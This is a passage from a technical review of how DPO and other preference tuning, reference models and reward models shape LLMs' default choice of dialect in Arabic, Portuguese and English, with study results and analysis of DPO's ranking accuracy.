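To isolate the reference model's effect, researchers would need to swap in a different one while keeping the starting weights and the preference data fixed. None of the following studies of Arabic, Portuguese and English does this. Most show that a finished model defaults to one dialect, and a few show which stage of training introduced the default.

Arabic provides the most direct evidence on translation. Modern Standard Arabic is the language of formal writing and the media, but Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and learn the standard language later. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) had more than a dozen models translate English into standard Arabic and 15 country dialects. They used two prompts, one specifying only Arabic and the other naming the dialect. They scored the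 output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

With the general prompt, GPT-4.1-mini scored 6.0 against Egyptian human translations and 4.8 against Syrian ones. When the prompt named the dialect, the scores rose to 23.6 and 20.8. For standard Arabic, the choice of prompt made almost no difference (16.6 and 16.4). The model could evidently write Egyptian and Syrian Arabic, but it mostly did so only when the prompt named the dialect.

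Several other models often translated into standard Arabic even when the prompt named a dialect. Jon and colleagues rated 100 Egyptian translations from each of four models separately for accuracy and dialect. EuroLLM-9B scored 93.0 for accuracy but only 36.4 for dialect, while Jais-2-70B, whose training included a lot of dialectal Arabic, scored 94.6 and 98.5. The test sentences are public and some models may have trained on them, which could inflate some scores but wouldn't readily explain why a model translates accurately into the wrong variety.

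Standard Arabic in the output is not always a sign of a default either. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had models translate dialogues in both directions between standard Arabic and 13 country dialects. A classifier scored the output from 0 (fully standard) to 1 (fully dialectal).

| Source of the translation | Dialect score, translating into dialect | Dialect score, translating into standard Arabic |
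|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Hala-9B | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Jais-7B | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Hala-9B wrote standard Arabic whatever the prompt asked for, which is consistent with a strong default. Jais-7B's output stayed close to the source's variety, whether standard or dialect, probably because the model left much of the text unchanged. High dialect scores can also mislead. Llama-3.1-8B had a dialect score of 0.51 when translating into dialect, but an automatic judge rated its translations 1.3 out of 5 overall. After supervised fine-tuning on the dialogues, its dialect score fell to 0.34 while the judge's rating rose to 1.7.

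A model can also default to one variety of a language without preference tuning. Meta's translation model NLLB was trained on parallel texts, without a KL penalty. *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection* (2026) compared it with a model fine-tuned on examples tagged by region and social register. NLLB had the higher BLEU score, 13.75, because it defaulted toward standard Arabic, but its output had little that was specific to any dialect. Choosing between the two by BLEU would therefore have favored the less dialectal model.

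Other automatic metrics have the same bias. Jon and colleagues found that COMET, a neural metric of translation quality, largely favoured standard Arabic translations over dialectal ones, even when it could compare them with a human translation in the dialect. If a developer used such a metric to label preference pairs, the standard translation would often be labelled as the preferred one. The tuned model would then default to standard Arabic because of its preference data, though an observer could easily attribute this to the reference model.

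*AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on eight country dialects of Arabic. Most of the models translated better from the dialects into English than from English into the dialects. Between standard Arabic and a dialect, the models did little better than leaving the source unchanged, and sometimes worse. Yet native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic did not rate the more dialectal responses as less fluent. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are reluctant to produce dialect rather than bad at writing it.

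### Defaults in conversation

In conversation, a model has to choose a variety even when the user hasn't asked for one. Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) tested this for Portuguese in *P3B3*, using 74 dialogues on everyday subjects such as transport and shopping. Two linguists wrote the user's side of each dialogue to avoid words that would reveal a variety, but chose topics on which the reply would have to use such words. An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European). Its scores agreed with the linguists' ratings at least as well as the linguists agreed with each other.

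Each model translated the dialogues three times, once with no instruction about which variety to use, once with a request for Brazilian Portuguese, and once with a request for European Portuguese.

| Model | No instruction | Asked for Brazilian | Asked for European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Gervásio-8B | 12.7 | 11.1 | 46.6 |
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
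| Gemma-3-12B | 23.4 | 4.9 | 92.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA-9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

Most of the 20 models leaned toward Brazilian Portuguese, which has far more text online than European Portuguese. Models with similarly strong defaults differed in how well they could switch varieties on request. Sabiá-4, a model built for Brazilian Portuguese, had the strongest Brazilian default but wrote mostly European Portuguese when asked. Qwen3-8B had nearly as strong a default and largely failed to switch. When asked for Brazilian Portuguese, AMALIA-9B, which a Portuguese team built for European Portuguese, stayed closer to the European variety than any other model did.

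The instruction appeared only in the first turn, and models that followed it weakly at the start tended to drift back toward Brazilian Portuguese in later turns. The weaker models also mixed the two varieties, such as by combining Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary. The five-choice calculation predicts mixtures like these when each feature has its own odds, but Ferreira and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare stages of training. A model trained on too little European Portuguese text could produce the same mixtures.

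### Which stage of training introduces the default

Post-training can make a model less likely to reply in dialect. Robinson and colleagues compared base models, which had only been pretrained, with their post-trained versions, but only in conversation, because translation requires a model to follow instructions. They prompted the models in dialect and scored each reply by multiplying the estimated probability that it was in dialect by the estimated probability that it came from the right country. The base version of Cohere's Command-R+ was among the best performers, and the post-trained version typically did worse, but both versions of Llama 3.1 were near the top.

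Robinson and colleagues suspect that post-training data makes the models default to standard Arabic. Existing labelled Arabic data is usually in the standard language, and newly written examples tend to have an official tone. Command-R+ could still write dialect after post-training, since adding five example exchanges to the prompt raised its dialect scores across tasks and genres. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian Arabic.

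The comparison probably overstates how well the base models do. They often repeat the prompt, which is in dialect. The researchers removed these copies before automatic scoring, but the repetition still contributed to the higher dialect ratings human annotators gave the Command-R+ base model. The annotators also found that model less fluent and worse at doing what the user asked.

If the base model was more dialectal than the finished one, pretraining didn't create the default, but the reference model may still have passed it on. SFT on formal Arabic could have created the default, and a KL penalty toward the SFT model could then have preserved it. The preference data could also have introduced it directly. Scores for only the base and finished models can't separate these explanations. *OLA* (2026) has the same limitation because it treated SFT and preference tuning as one stage. It studied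 a related problem, the choice of reply language when users mix Korean and English, and found that Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3.1 answered in Korean more often after post-training, including when they should have answered in English.

In other cases, the model already has the default after pretraining. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, measured the probabilities that five pretrained models gave to different versions of the same Arabic sentence. Standard Arabic most often received a higher probability than the dialects of Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan in every model except NileChat-4B, whose developers had continued its pretraining on Egyptian text.

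The researchers then took sentences in Sa'idi, the less prestigious dialect of southern Egypt, and replaced Sa'idi features with their Cairo equivalents or with meaningless forms. The Cairo version was the most probable about 80% of the time in four of the models and about 50% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. The meaningless version was the most probable only about 2% of the time (11% for Llama), so the models did not treat Sa'idi as mere error. Most test items changed only one feature, so the Cairo form was usually more probable even when the rest of the sentence was Sa'idi. The surrounding dialect therefore doesn't always make a matching form more probable, and the assumption of independent choices may be more realistic than it looks.

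These probabilities are close to the ones used in the odds rule, but they can't be used there directly. Eida and colleagues divided each sentence's log-probability by its length and gave the models no prompt. Also, the reference model in preference tuning is usually an SFT model, whose probabilities may differ from those of the pretrained model it was trained from.

A default can persist through fine-tuning intended to change it. Gervásio-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers fine-tuned for European Portuguese. With no instruction about which variety to use, it scored 12.7 on the *P3B3* scale, against 12.6 for the original. When asked for European Portuguese, it scored slightly lower than the original. A KL penalty isn't needed to explain this, since the starting weights may be enough, or the fine-tuning may have been too light.

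AMALIA's scores can be compared immediately before and after preference tuning. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was built by changing the last phase of EuroLLM-9B's pretraining to include 5.8 billion tokens from the Portuguese web archive, then applying SFT and finally DPO at β = 0.1. On an earlier version of the Portuguese test, when instructed to use the European variety, the SFT model scored 91.3 and the DPO model 95.9. EuroLLM-9B scored 70.5.

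The reference model already wrote European Portuguese, so DPO did not have to overcome a default here. The 4.6-point gain shows that DPO at β = 0.1 can strengthen an existing tendency, but it doesn't show what would happen if the reference model wrote Brazilian Portuguese and the raters preferred European.

The preference data may account for much of the gain. Simplício and colleagues noticed that some Portuguese abilities were declining and added pairs of Portuguese answers whose rejected answers came from the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Even the larger Qwen3-8B scored only 18.9 on the same test. If the small model also leans toward Brazilian Portuguese, many of these pairs would have taught the policy to avoid that dialect, even if no one intended it.

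Translation into European Portuguese did not improve after DPO. The score on FRMT, a test of translation into regional varieties, went from 70.5 after SFT to 70.2 after DPO. That score measures overlap with a human translation and may not reflect changes in dialect well. EuroLLM-9B scored 70.4, although its conversational Portuguese was far less European than AMALIA's. On another test, in which the model completes a sentence with a European or a Brazilian word, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 67.1%, a difference of only three of the 70 answers.

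Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, followed a dialect through the whole training process. They worked with three small open models and three varieties of English: Australian, Indian and Northern British. First they continued the models' pretraining on about 20 million tokens from 18 national and regional varieties. For SFT, they took preferred answers from a public dataset and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in the target dialect. They then tuned each SFT model in three separate ways:

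- DPO at β = 0.1, with the dialect version of an answer as the preferred response and the standard English original as the rejected one.
- GRPO at β = 0.02. This reinforcement learning method samples several responses to a prompt, here four, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
- GSPO, also at β = 0.02, which is similar but weights whole responses where GRPO weights individual tokens.

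A separate set of hand-written rules counted dialect features in the output. For Indian English, where the counts are most reliable, the features were almost absent after continued pretraining. Their counts rose sharply after SFT on dialect text, and later tuning only moved the counts up or down. SFT thus introduced most of the dialect, and all later tuning started from the SFT model.

For comparison, Painter and colleagues also tuned models after SFT on ordinary English answers, rewarding them for dialect features in general rather than for a target variety. In the researchers' examples, these models' replies remained neutral. Human annotators who compared GRPO models from the two groups chose the one with dialect SFT as more dialectal in 71% of decided cases for Indian English and 85% for Northern British, but only 34% for Australian.

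The results for Indian and Northern British English are what one would expect if a policy stays close to its SFT model, but they don't isolate the effect of the reference model, because the two groups also differed in their SFT data, starting weights and rewards. The KL penalty was also very weak, at β = 0.02. The training put rewards on a common scale and gave the dialect score a weight of 0.8, so a gain of one standard deviation in that score would multiply a response's odds at the optimum by roughly $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$. Training to the exact optimum would therefore have overcome almost any default in the reference model. If these policies stayed neutral, the more likely reasons are that training stopped well short of the optimum, that the samples contained too little dialect to reinforce, or that the reward measured the wrong thing.

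### Rewards that misjudge or disfavour dialect

The reward in *DiaLLM* measured the wrong thing, at least partly. It came from a classifier that estimated how many features from a linguistic atlas of English a response contained. GRPO scored highest of the three methods on all three model families, but when an automatic judge compared the methods' Llama responses, it ranked GRPO's as the least dialectal for every variety. Independent feature counts were also inconsistent with the reward. For Qwen3-8B, there were 0.87 dialect features per thousand tokens after GRPO, compared with 2.34 after SFT alone.

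In one of its Northern British replies, the Qwen policy wrote about decisions that "align with me core values". *Me* for *my* is a real feature of the dialect, but few people would use it in such a formal phrase. The atlas records which features exist in a variety, but not how often or in what contexts speakers use them, so a policy can earn a high reward without sounding like a speaker of the dialect.

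DPO's outputs, by contrast, scored lower on the atlas-based measure than the SFT model's, but human annotators most often chose DPO as the most dialectal method for Indian English (50% of votes) and Northern British English (52%). For Australian English, GSPO came first with 36%. Only two people judged each variety, and the two judges of Indian English agreed on this question in 12% of cases, so the human ranking of the three methods is weak evidence. A mismatch between the reward and the independent feature counts appears in two of the three model families and doesn't depend on these votes.

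DPO's lower score also shows that the exact optimum is not a reliable prediction of how a trained model will behave. The dialect version won every DPO training pair, and with unanimous preferences the exact optimum would never choose the standard version over the dialect one, at any β. But the trained policies scored slightly lower than the SFT models they started from.

A reward model trained on human judgements can be biased against a dialect from the start. This bias is the main alternative to the reference model as an explanation of dialect defaults. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language and what they call White Mainstream English. They used validated rules of grammar and pronunciation to convert 1,843 examples from a standard test of reward models into African American Language. Each example had a prompt, a preferred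 response and a rejected one.

Every reward model picked the preferred response less often in the converted text. The drop averaged about 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. All 17 also scored the mainstream version of a response higher than the converted version, usually by a moderate or large margin. They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language, so a policy tuned on these rewards would learn to answer speakers of that dialect in mainstream English.

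The results for text written by people were much less consistent. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, each paired with a version that a person had rewritten in mainstream English. Six reward models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the original and two showed no clear preference. Part of the penalty in the main experiment may therefore have been due to awkward conversion. In an earlier validation of the pronunciation rules, raters gave the output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the tweets came without prompts and look little like the responses that reward models normally score, so this test isn't conclusive either.

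If a reward model gives dialect B lower rewards than A, weakening the penalty by decreasing β makes the default to A stronger. Suppose the hypothetical translator's reward model wrongly predicts that readers prefer B in only 30% of comparisons. B's share at the optimum is then 2.2% at β = 1 and about 0.001% at β = 0.1. With an accurate reward model, the translator also defaults to A at β = 1, but the same decrease in β raises B's share from 11% to 99.6%.

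Some of the 17 reward models were DPO models, whose results bear more directly on the reference model. Mire and colleagues scored them by implicit reward, which cancels out any default the policy merely kept from its reference model. The implicit rewards of tulu-2-dpo-7b were higher for mainstream English in the converted examples, so tuning had moved it further toward mainstream English than its reference model. With the human-written pairs, its implicit rewards were higher for African American Language. The direction in which tuning shifts a model thus seems to depend heavily on the kind of text.

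*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) draws the same distinction between what a model does and what its latest update favours. It measures spelling, register and dialect grammar at every post-training stage that developers have released. Of the dialect studies, it comes closest to isolating the effect of the starting model. If a model still writes mostly in dialect A after an update that favoured dialect B, the default came from an earlier stage. The design doesn't show whether the KL penalty, the starting weights or too little training kept the default in place.

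## Why DPO training seldom reverses the reference model's rankings

Real DPO runs stop well before the exact optimum the odds rule describes. By then the policy has usually corrected only a few of the pairs the reference model ranked wrongly. A policy's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, meaning that it gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

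### What the DPO loss rewards

For a single pair, let $m$ be the log-ratio of the policy's probability for the preferred response to its probability for the rejected one. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-ratio of rejected to preferred, which is positive when the reference model assigns the rejected response a higher probability. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(m+c))$.

The policy ranks the pair correctly when $m$ is at least zero, but the loss depends on $m+c$, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Training normally starts from a copy of the reference model, so for every pair $m+c$ starts at zero and the loss starts at log 2, or 0.693, whether or not the reference model ranks the pair correctly.

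Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient, which in this notation is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m+c)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A training step raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, with each pair weighted by $\sigma(-\beta(m+c))$. This weight starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still prefers the wrong response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

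In the hypothetical translator example, the reference model uses dialect A 95% of the time and B 5%, and the reader preferred B in a training pair. If training at β = 0.1 raises B's share to 27%, the loss on that pair falls to 0.60 and the implicit reward now favours B, but the policy still writes A nearly three times as often. In the sentence with five independent dialect choices, the same drop in loss leaves the all-A translation about 350,000 times as probable as the all-B one.

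In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho explains the problem by replacing DPO's smooth loss with a hinge loss, which is zero once the policy's odds for the preferred response are at least as high as the reference model's. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the policy can meet this condition and still rank the pair wrongly. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model meets the condition on every pair, so it has almost nothing to learn.

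In ordinary DPO, pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly start with the same weight as the others, so Cho overstates the problem in concluding that DPO learns mostly from correctly ranked pairs. The conclusion is more accurate for a variant in which the reference term has its own coefficient, larger than β, because wrongly ranked pairs then start with less weight than correctly ranked ones. Cho separates the two coefficients because two reference models can rank every response identically but differ in how extreme their probabilities are, and ordinary DPO would give the policy a different target for each model.

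### The loss threshold for a correct ranking

Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Because $-\log\sigma$ is decreasing, $-\log\sigma(\beta(m+c))$ is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ exactly when $m+c\ge c$, that is, when $m\ge 0$.

The threshold is above 0.693 for a pair that the reference model ranks correctly, so the policy meets it from the start. It is lower for other pairs and falls quickly as $c$ grows. The table gives the threshold at β = 0.1 and the pair's weight in the gradient when the policy reaches that threshold.

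| Reference odds against the preferred response | $c$ | Loss needed | Weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 19 to 1 (one dialect choice) | 2.9 | 0.557 | 0.43 |
| 2.5 million to 1 (five choices) | 14.7 | 0.207 | 0.19 |
| About $10^{43}$ to 1 | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

These thresholds agree with the odds rule. If 70% of readers prefer B, the best possible policy has an implicit reward that also favours B with probability 70%, so its loss on the comparisons B won is −log 0.7, or 0.357. That is below the 0.557 needed to reverse the ranking in the sentence with one choice but above the 0.207 needed in the sentence with five, so perfect training would correct only the first ranking. To reach 0.207, the policy would have to fit individual labels more closely than the readers' real preferences justify.

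To reverse a ranking, training must also raise $m$ from $-c$ to zero. This distance depends on the policy's starting parameters and would be the same if the loss contained no reference model. The reference term makes the distance harder to cover by reducing the pair's weight in the gradient as $m$ rises. For the 19-to-1 pair, the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.43, so a policy that fails to reverse such a ranking at β = 0.1 probably hasn't trained for long enough. For pairs with much larger errors, the drop in weight is itself a serious obstacle.

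Chen and colleagues extend the result to identity preference optimisation (IPO), which limits how far unanimous preferences can move the policy. IPO's loss is zero when $m$ equals $-c+1/(2\beta)$, so a policy with zero loss ranks the pair wrongly if $c$ is greater than $1/(2\beta)$. At β = 0.1, this happens whenever the reference odds against the preferred response exceed about 148 to 1. Perfect training with IPO would leave the five-choice sentence wrongly ranked even if every reader preferred B.

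### How often rankings change in practice

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of a range of open models on six preference datasets. Most of the tuned models scored below 60%. The clear exception was a synthetic dataset where length-adjusted accuracy reached 95%, but most of the untuned models also scored above 90% on it.

The ranking accuracy of two models barely rose after DPO. On a set of pairs from AlpacaFarm, a test bed for preference tuning, Tulu 2 7B went from 41.9% to 42.1% and Zephyr 7B from 41.5% to 42.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses didn't raise ranking accuracy much either. The researchers don't find this surprising, since such training includes no information about which of two responses is better.

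They then used the odds rule to calculate how accurate each model would be if training had reached the exact optimum. This requires knowing how raters split on each pair, so they used the AlpacaFarm pairs, which have four raters each. They didn't know every model's β, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table lists the median result as the ideal accuracy.

| Model | Actual, length-adjusted | Ideal, length-adjusted | Actual, unadjusted | Ideal, unadjusted |
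|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gaps between actual and ideal accuracy range from 19 to 59 percentage points, but the ideal accuracies not adjusted for length look too high. Chen and colleagues treated a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1. At β = 10, the odds rule raises those odds to the power 0.1, so even a unanimous vote only doubles the reference model's odds. Ideal accuracy should then be close to the reference model's own, which was about 42% for Tulu 2. Yet the lowest unadjusted ideal accuracy they report for Tulu 2 at any β is 91%. That would require about half of all pairs to be nearly tied under the reference model, which is unlikely for whole responses. The length-adjusted gaps, which range from 19 to 44 points,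 are more plausible.

The researchers also gathered more direct evidence by running DPO three times each on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. In each run they tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily, but mostly because the policy widened its margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

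Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after held-out loss had reached its lowest point, when the model was overfitting. Accuracy was measured on training pairs, so the problem wasn't a failure to generalise to new data. Developers who stop training at the lowest held-out loss, as is good practice, would therefore keep most of the reference model's rankings. The experiments cover only one dataset, but the threshold theorem applies to any dataset.

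### Pairs on which the reference model prefers the rejected response

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call a pair "pessimistic" if the reference model prefers the rejected response. They argue that DPO suffers from "premature satisfaction" on such pairs, because the gradient shrinks as soon as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still prefers the rejected response. In their example, β is 1, the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response are −3, and the policy's have risen to −1. The pair's gradient weight has dropped to 0.12, whereas it would be 0.73 without the reference term. At β = 0.1 the two weights would be 0.45 and 0.52, so with a small β the effect matters mainly for pairs with large errors.

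One possible remedy is to use a better reference model. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4. One version was only pretrained, the second had also gone through SFT, and the third had been tuned with SimPO, a reference-free method. Stronger versions had fewer pessimistic pairs, but about 45% of pairs were pessimistic even for the SimPO model. Length may explain some of these, because the researchers compared the probabilities of whole responses, which tend to be lower for longer responses, and preferred responses tend to be longer.

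Their remedy, HyPO, removes the reference model from the loss on pessimistic pairs and leaves DPO unchanged on the rest. It does this by replacing $c$ with zero whenever $c$ is positive. The loss on a pessimistic pair becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which falls below 0.693 exactly when the policy corrects the ranking. In the translator example, the 19-to-1 pair would start with a loss of 0.85, so the loss would now reflect the reference model's error.

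In a controlled comparison, DPO and HyPO training started from the same SFT checkpoint and used identical settings. The final policy ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly under DPO and 60.4% under HyPO. An automatic judge preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's 56% of the time.

This comparison changes the anchor but keeps the starting weights and preference data fixed. Removing the anchor's pull on pessimistic pairs gained 4.5 percentage points, but the policy still ranked about 40% of pairs wrongly. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from something else, such as the starting weights, too little training, differences in length or unreliable labels. The comparison used a single run with one model, so the exact split between the anchor and other causes is uncertain.

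The headline result is larger, with HyPO scoring on average 41.2% higher than DPO, in relative terms, on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use automatic judges. But the full method also uses a SimPO-tuned reference model and adds a fixed margin that the policy must exceed. For Llama-3 on AlpacaEval, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with about 4.7 without the two additions. Ignoring pessimistic references therefore accounts for roughly half of that gain.

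HyPO assumes that the labels are right. If a rater made a mistake and the reference model correctly prefers the rejected response, HyPO trains harder on the mistake than DPO would. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. DPO gives less weight to pairs where the reference model prefers the rejected response, which makes inherited faults hard to correct but can also protect the policy from bad labels.

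### When the policy cannot express the preferences

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Their proof requires a policy that can represent any probability distribution. In the 2025 conference talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan points out that real language models don't meet this condition. They have a limited number of weights, and changing one to favour a response also changes the probabilities of many other responses.

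The paper behind the talk works out the consequences. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO looks for the best fit to the true reward $r^*$ among the implicit rewards that the policy can express, a set they call $\mathcal{R}^\beta$. For a single prompt, the reward it finds is

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}^\beta}\ \sum_{y,y'}n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y\succ y')\,\|\,P_r(y\succ y')\big)$$

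where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the data compare two responses and $P_r$ is the preference probability under reward $r$. If the true reward is in the set, DPO finds it. If not, the estimate is "misspecified", a statistician's term for fitting a model that cannot match the process that produced the data. The answer then depends on which pairs the developers happened to compare most often, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

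The smallest example has one prompt and three responses, X, Y and Z. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so Y is best. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely, and any change to θ that makes X more likely makes Y less likely.

Suppose β is 1 and nearly all the comparisons are between X and Z. X wins 73% of them, so DPO sets θ close to 1. The policy then gives X a probability of 67%, Z 24% and Y, the best response, only 9%. Average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between X and Y, DPO sets θ near −0.5. Y's probability rises to 51% and average reward to about 1.2. Raters' preferences are the same in both cases. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not reduce the average reward, because it can always leave the policy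 unchanged.

The reference model determines which changes DPO training can make. When β is large and the policy stays close to its starting point, the rewards the policy can express depend on how the reference model's log-probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For example, if a translation model's weights closely link dialect B with informal wording, training on comparisons that favour formal translations could make the model use B less, even if readers like B.

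The proposed correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward to fit the part of the preferences that the policy cannot express. A penalty discourages using these numbers to fit what the policy could learn. Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO raised its ranking accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test by 32% relative to the starting model, compared with 14% for DPO. The AuxDPO-trained model also answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, compared with 27.1% for the DPO-trained model and 25.4% for the starting model.

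Misspecification probably isn't the main reason Chen and colleagues saw so few corrections. Their models learned many more of the training rankings when training continued to the point of overfitting, so the weights could express them. DPO also changes rankings more readily in some settings. When Gopalan and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of RewardBench 2, ordinary DPO raised the same model's ranking accuracy by 56% in relative terms. The finding that DPO corrects fewer than 10% of pairs may therefore not hold in other settings.

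### Length and win rate

Because a response's probability shrinks with its length, ranking accuracy suffers when raters prefer the longer response. One of the hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues found comes from a conversation about VPN services, in which the user says they will check reviews on Trustpilot. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference log-ratio is 457.6, so at β = 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the policy ranked this pair correctly. After training, the loss was 3.05. Ranking such a pair incorrectly doesn't mean that the policy prefers brief replies in general, because the probability of giving long advice is spread over a vast number of wordings.

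Adjusting for length by averaging the probability per token raises many of the scores below 50% above that mark, but most models remain only slightly above chance. For example, Tulu 2 DPO goes from 46.1% to 51.4% on the test split of Anthropic's dataset. Length therefore explains only part of the poor performance.

The adjusted figure uses the average log-probability per token, but a model that samples one token at a time produces responses according to their total probability. Chen and colleagues note that it isn't clear how one would sample according to the average. *SimPO* (2024) treats the average as the quantity that guides generation, and criticises DPO because its implicit reward can order responses differently. Yuan and colleagues cite that paper's finding that the two orderings agree on only about half of pairs after DPO. Two dialect versions of a sentence usually have similar lengths,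 so the choice between average and total probability should matter less for them.

A more basic objection is that developers want good responses, and ranking two fixed strings measures that indirectly at best. The usual alternative is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to another model's. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how common each response is in the data. They also find that how well training optimises its objective predicts performance better than the choice of objective does, which is another reason not to rely on the exact optimum alone. Chen and colleagues, who include both of these researchers, use ranking accuracy to study what training does and don't recommend it as a measure of quality either.

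Early in the training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy rose along with win rate, which GPT-4 judged on 500 responses. As the policy's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

They then varied the strength of the reference term, using the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+\gamma c)\big)$$

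with nine values of γ from 0 to 2. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1. The threshold for a correct ranking becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$. At γ = 0 it is 0.693 for every pair, and at γ = 2 the 19-to-1 pair needs a loss of 0.44 where ordinary DPO needs 0.557. When γ was 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. Across the whole range, the policies that travelled furthest from the starting weights ranked more pairs correctly but won fewer comparisons. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the ability to write well that the model gained in pretraining. Weakening the reference term can therefore correct more rankings and still produce a worse model.

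The two measures can diverge because DPO trains on particular strings, while the win rate depends on whatever the policy generates. Cho observes in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* that a low loss on a fixed set of pairs gives no reason to expect the preferred responses to be more probable than an arbitrary third response.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *3D-Properties* with a small network that chooses among ten responses, two of which never appear in the preference data. Under DPO, the preferred responses' probabilities rose and then fell, while the rejected responses' probabilities fell almost to zero. The lost probability went to the two unseen responses. They calculate that the loss becomes more sensitive to a response's probability as that probability shrinks, so late in training DPO mostly suppresses rejected responses and does little to promote preferred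 ones. The effect was milder when the policy initially gave both preferred and rejected responses fairly high probabilities.

A translator could therefore rank B above A on every training pair and still write mostly mixtures of the two dialects. It could also become more accurate and fluent, win most comparisons with its reference model, and still write in dialect A. To find out whether the default has survived, one has to count how often each dialect appears in its translations.

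## When the reference model writes the responses that people compare

Raters can choose only among the responses they see, and those responses often come from the reference model or a closely related model. A feature that the reference model rarely produces is then also rare in the preference data, even if people would like it very much.

### How often raters see a rare feature

The hypothetical translator's reference model uses dialect B in 5% of its translations. If the developer draws two independent samples for each sentence and asks a reader to choose between them, on average both will be in dialect A in 90.25% of pairs and both in B in 0.25%. The samples will differ in dialect in the remaining 9.5% (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and only these pairs provide information about which dialect readers prefer.

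If the translations differed only in dialect, 50 contrasting pairs would be enough to distinguish a 70% preference from an even split about four times in five. The table gives the number of pairs a developer would have to collect, on average, to get 50 contrasting ones.

| B's share of samples | Pairs that contrast A and B | Pairs with no B | Pairs needed for 50 contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 100 |
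| 5% | 9.5% | 90% | about 530 |
| 1% | 2% | 98% | about 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | about 25,000 |

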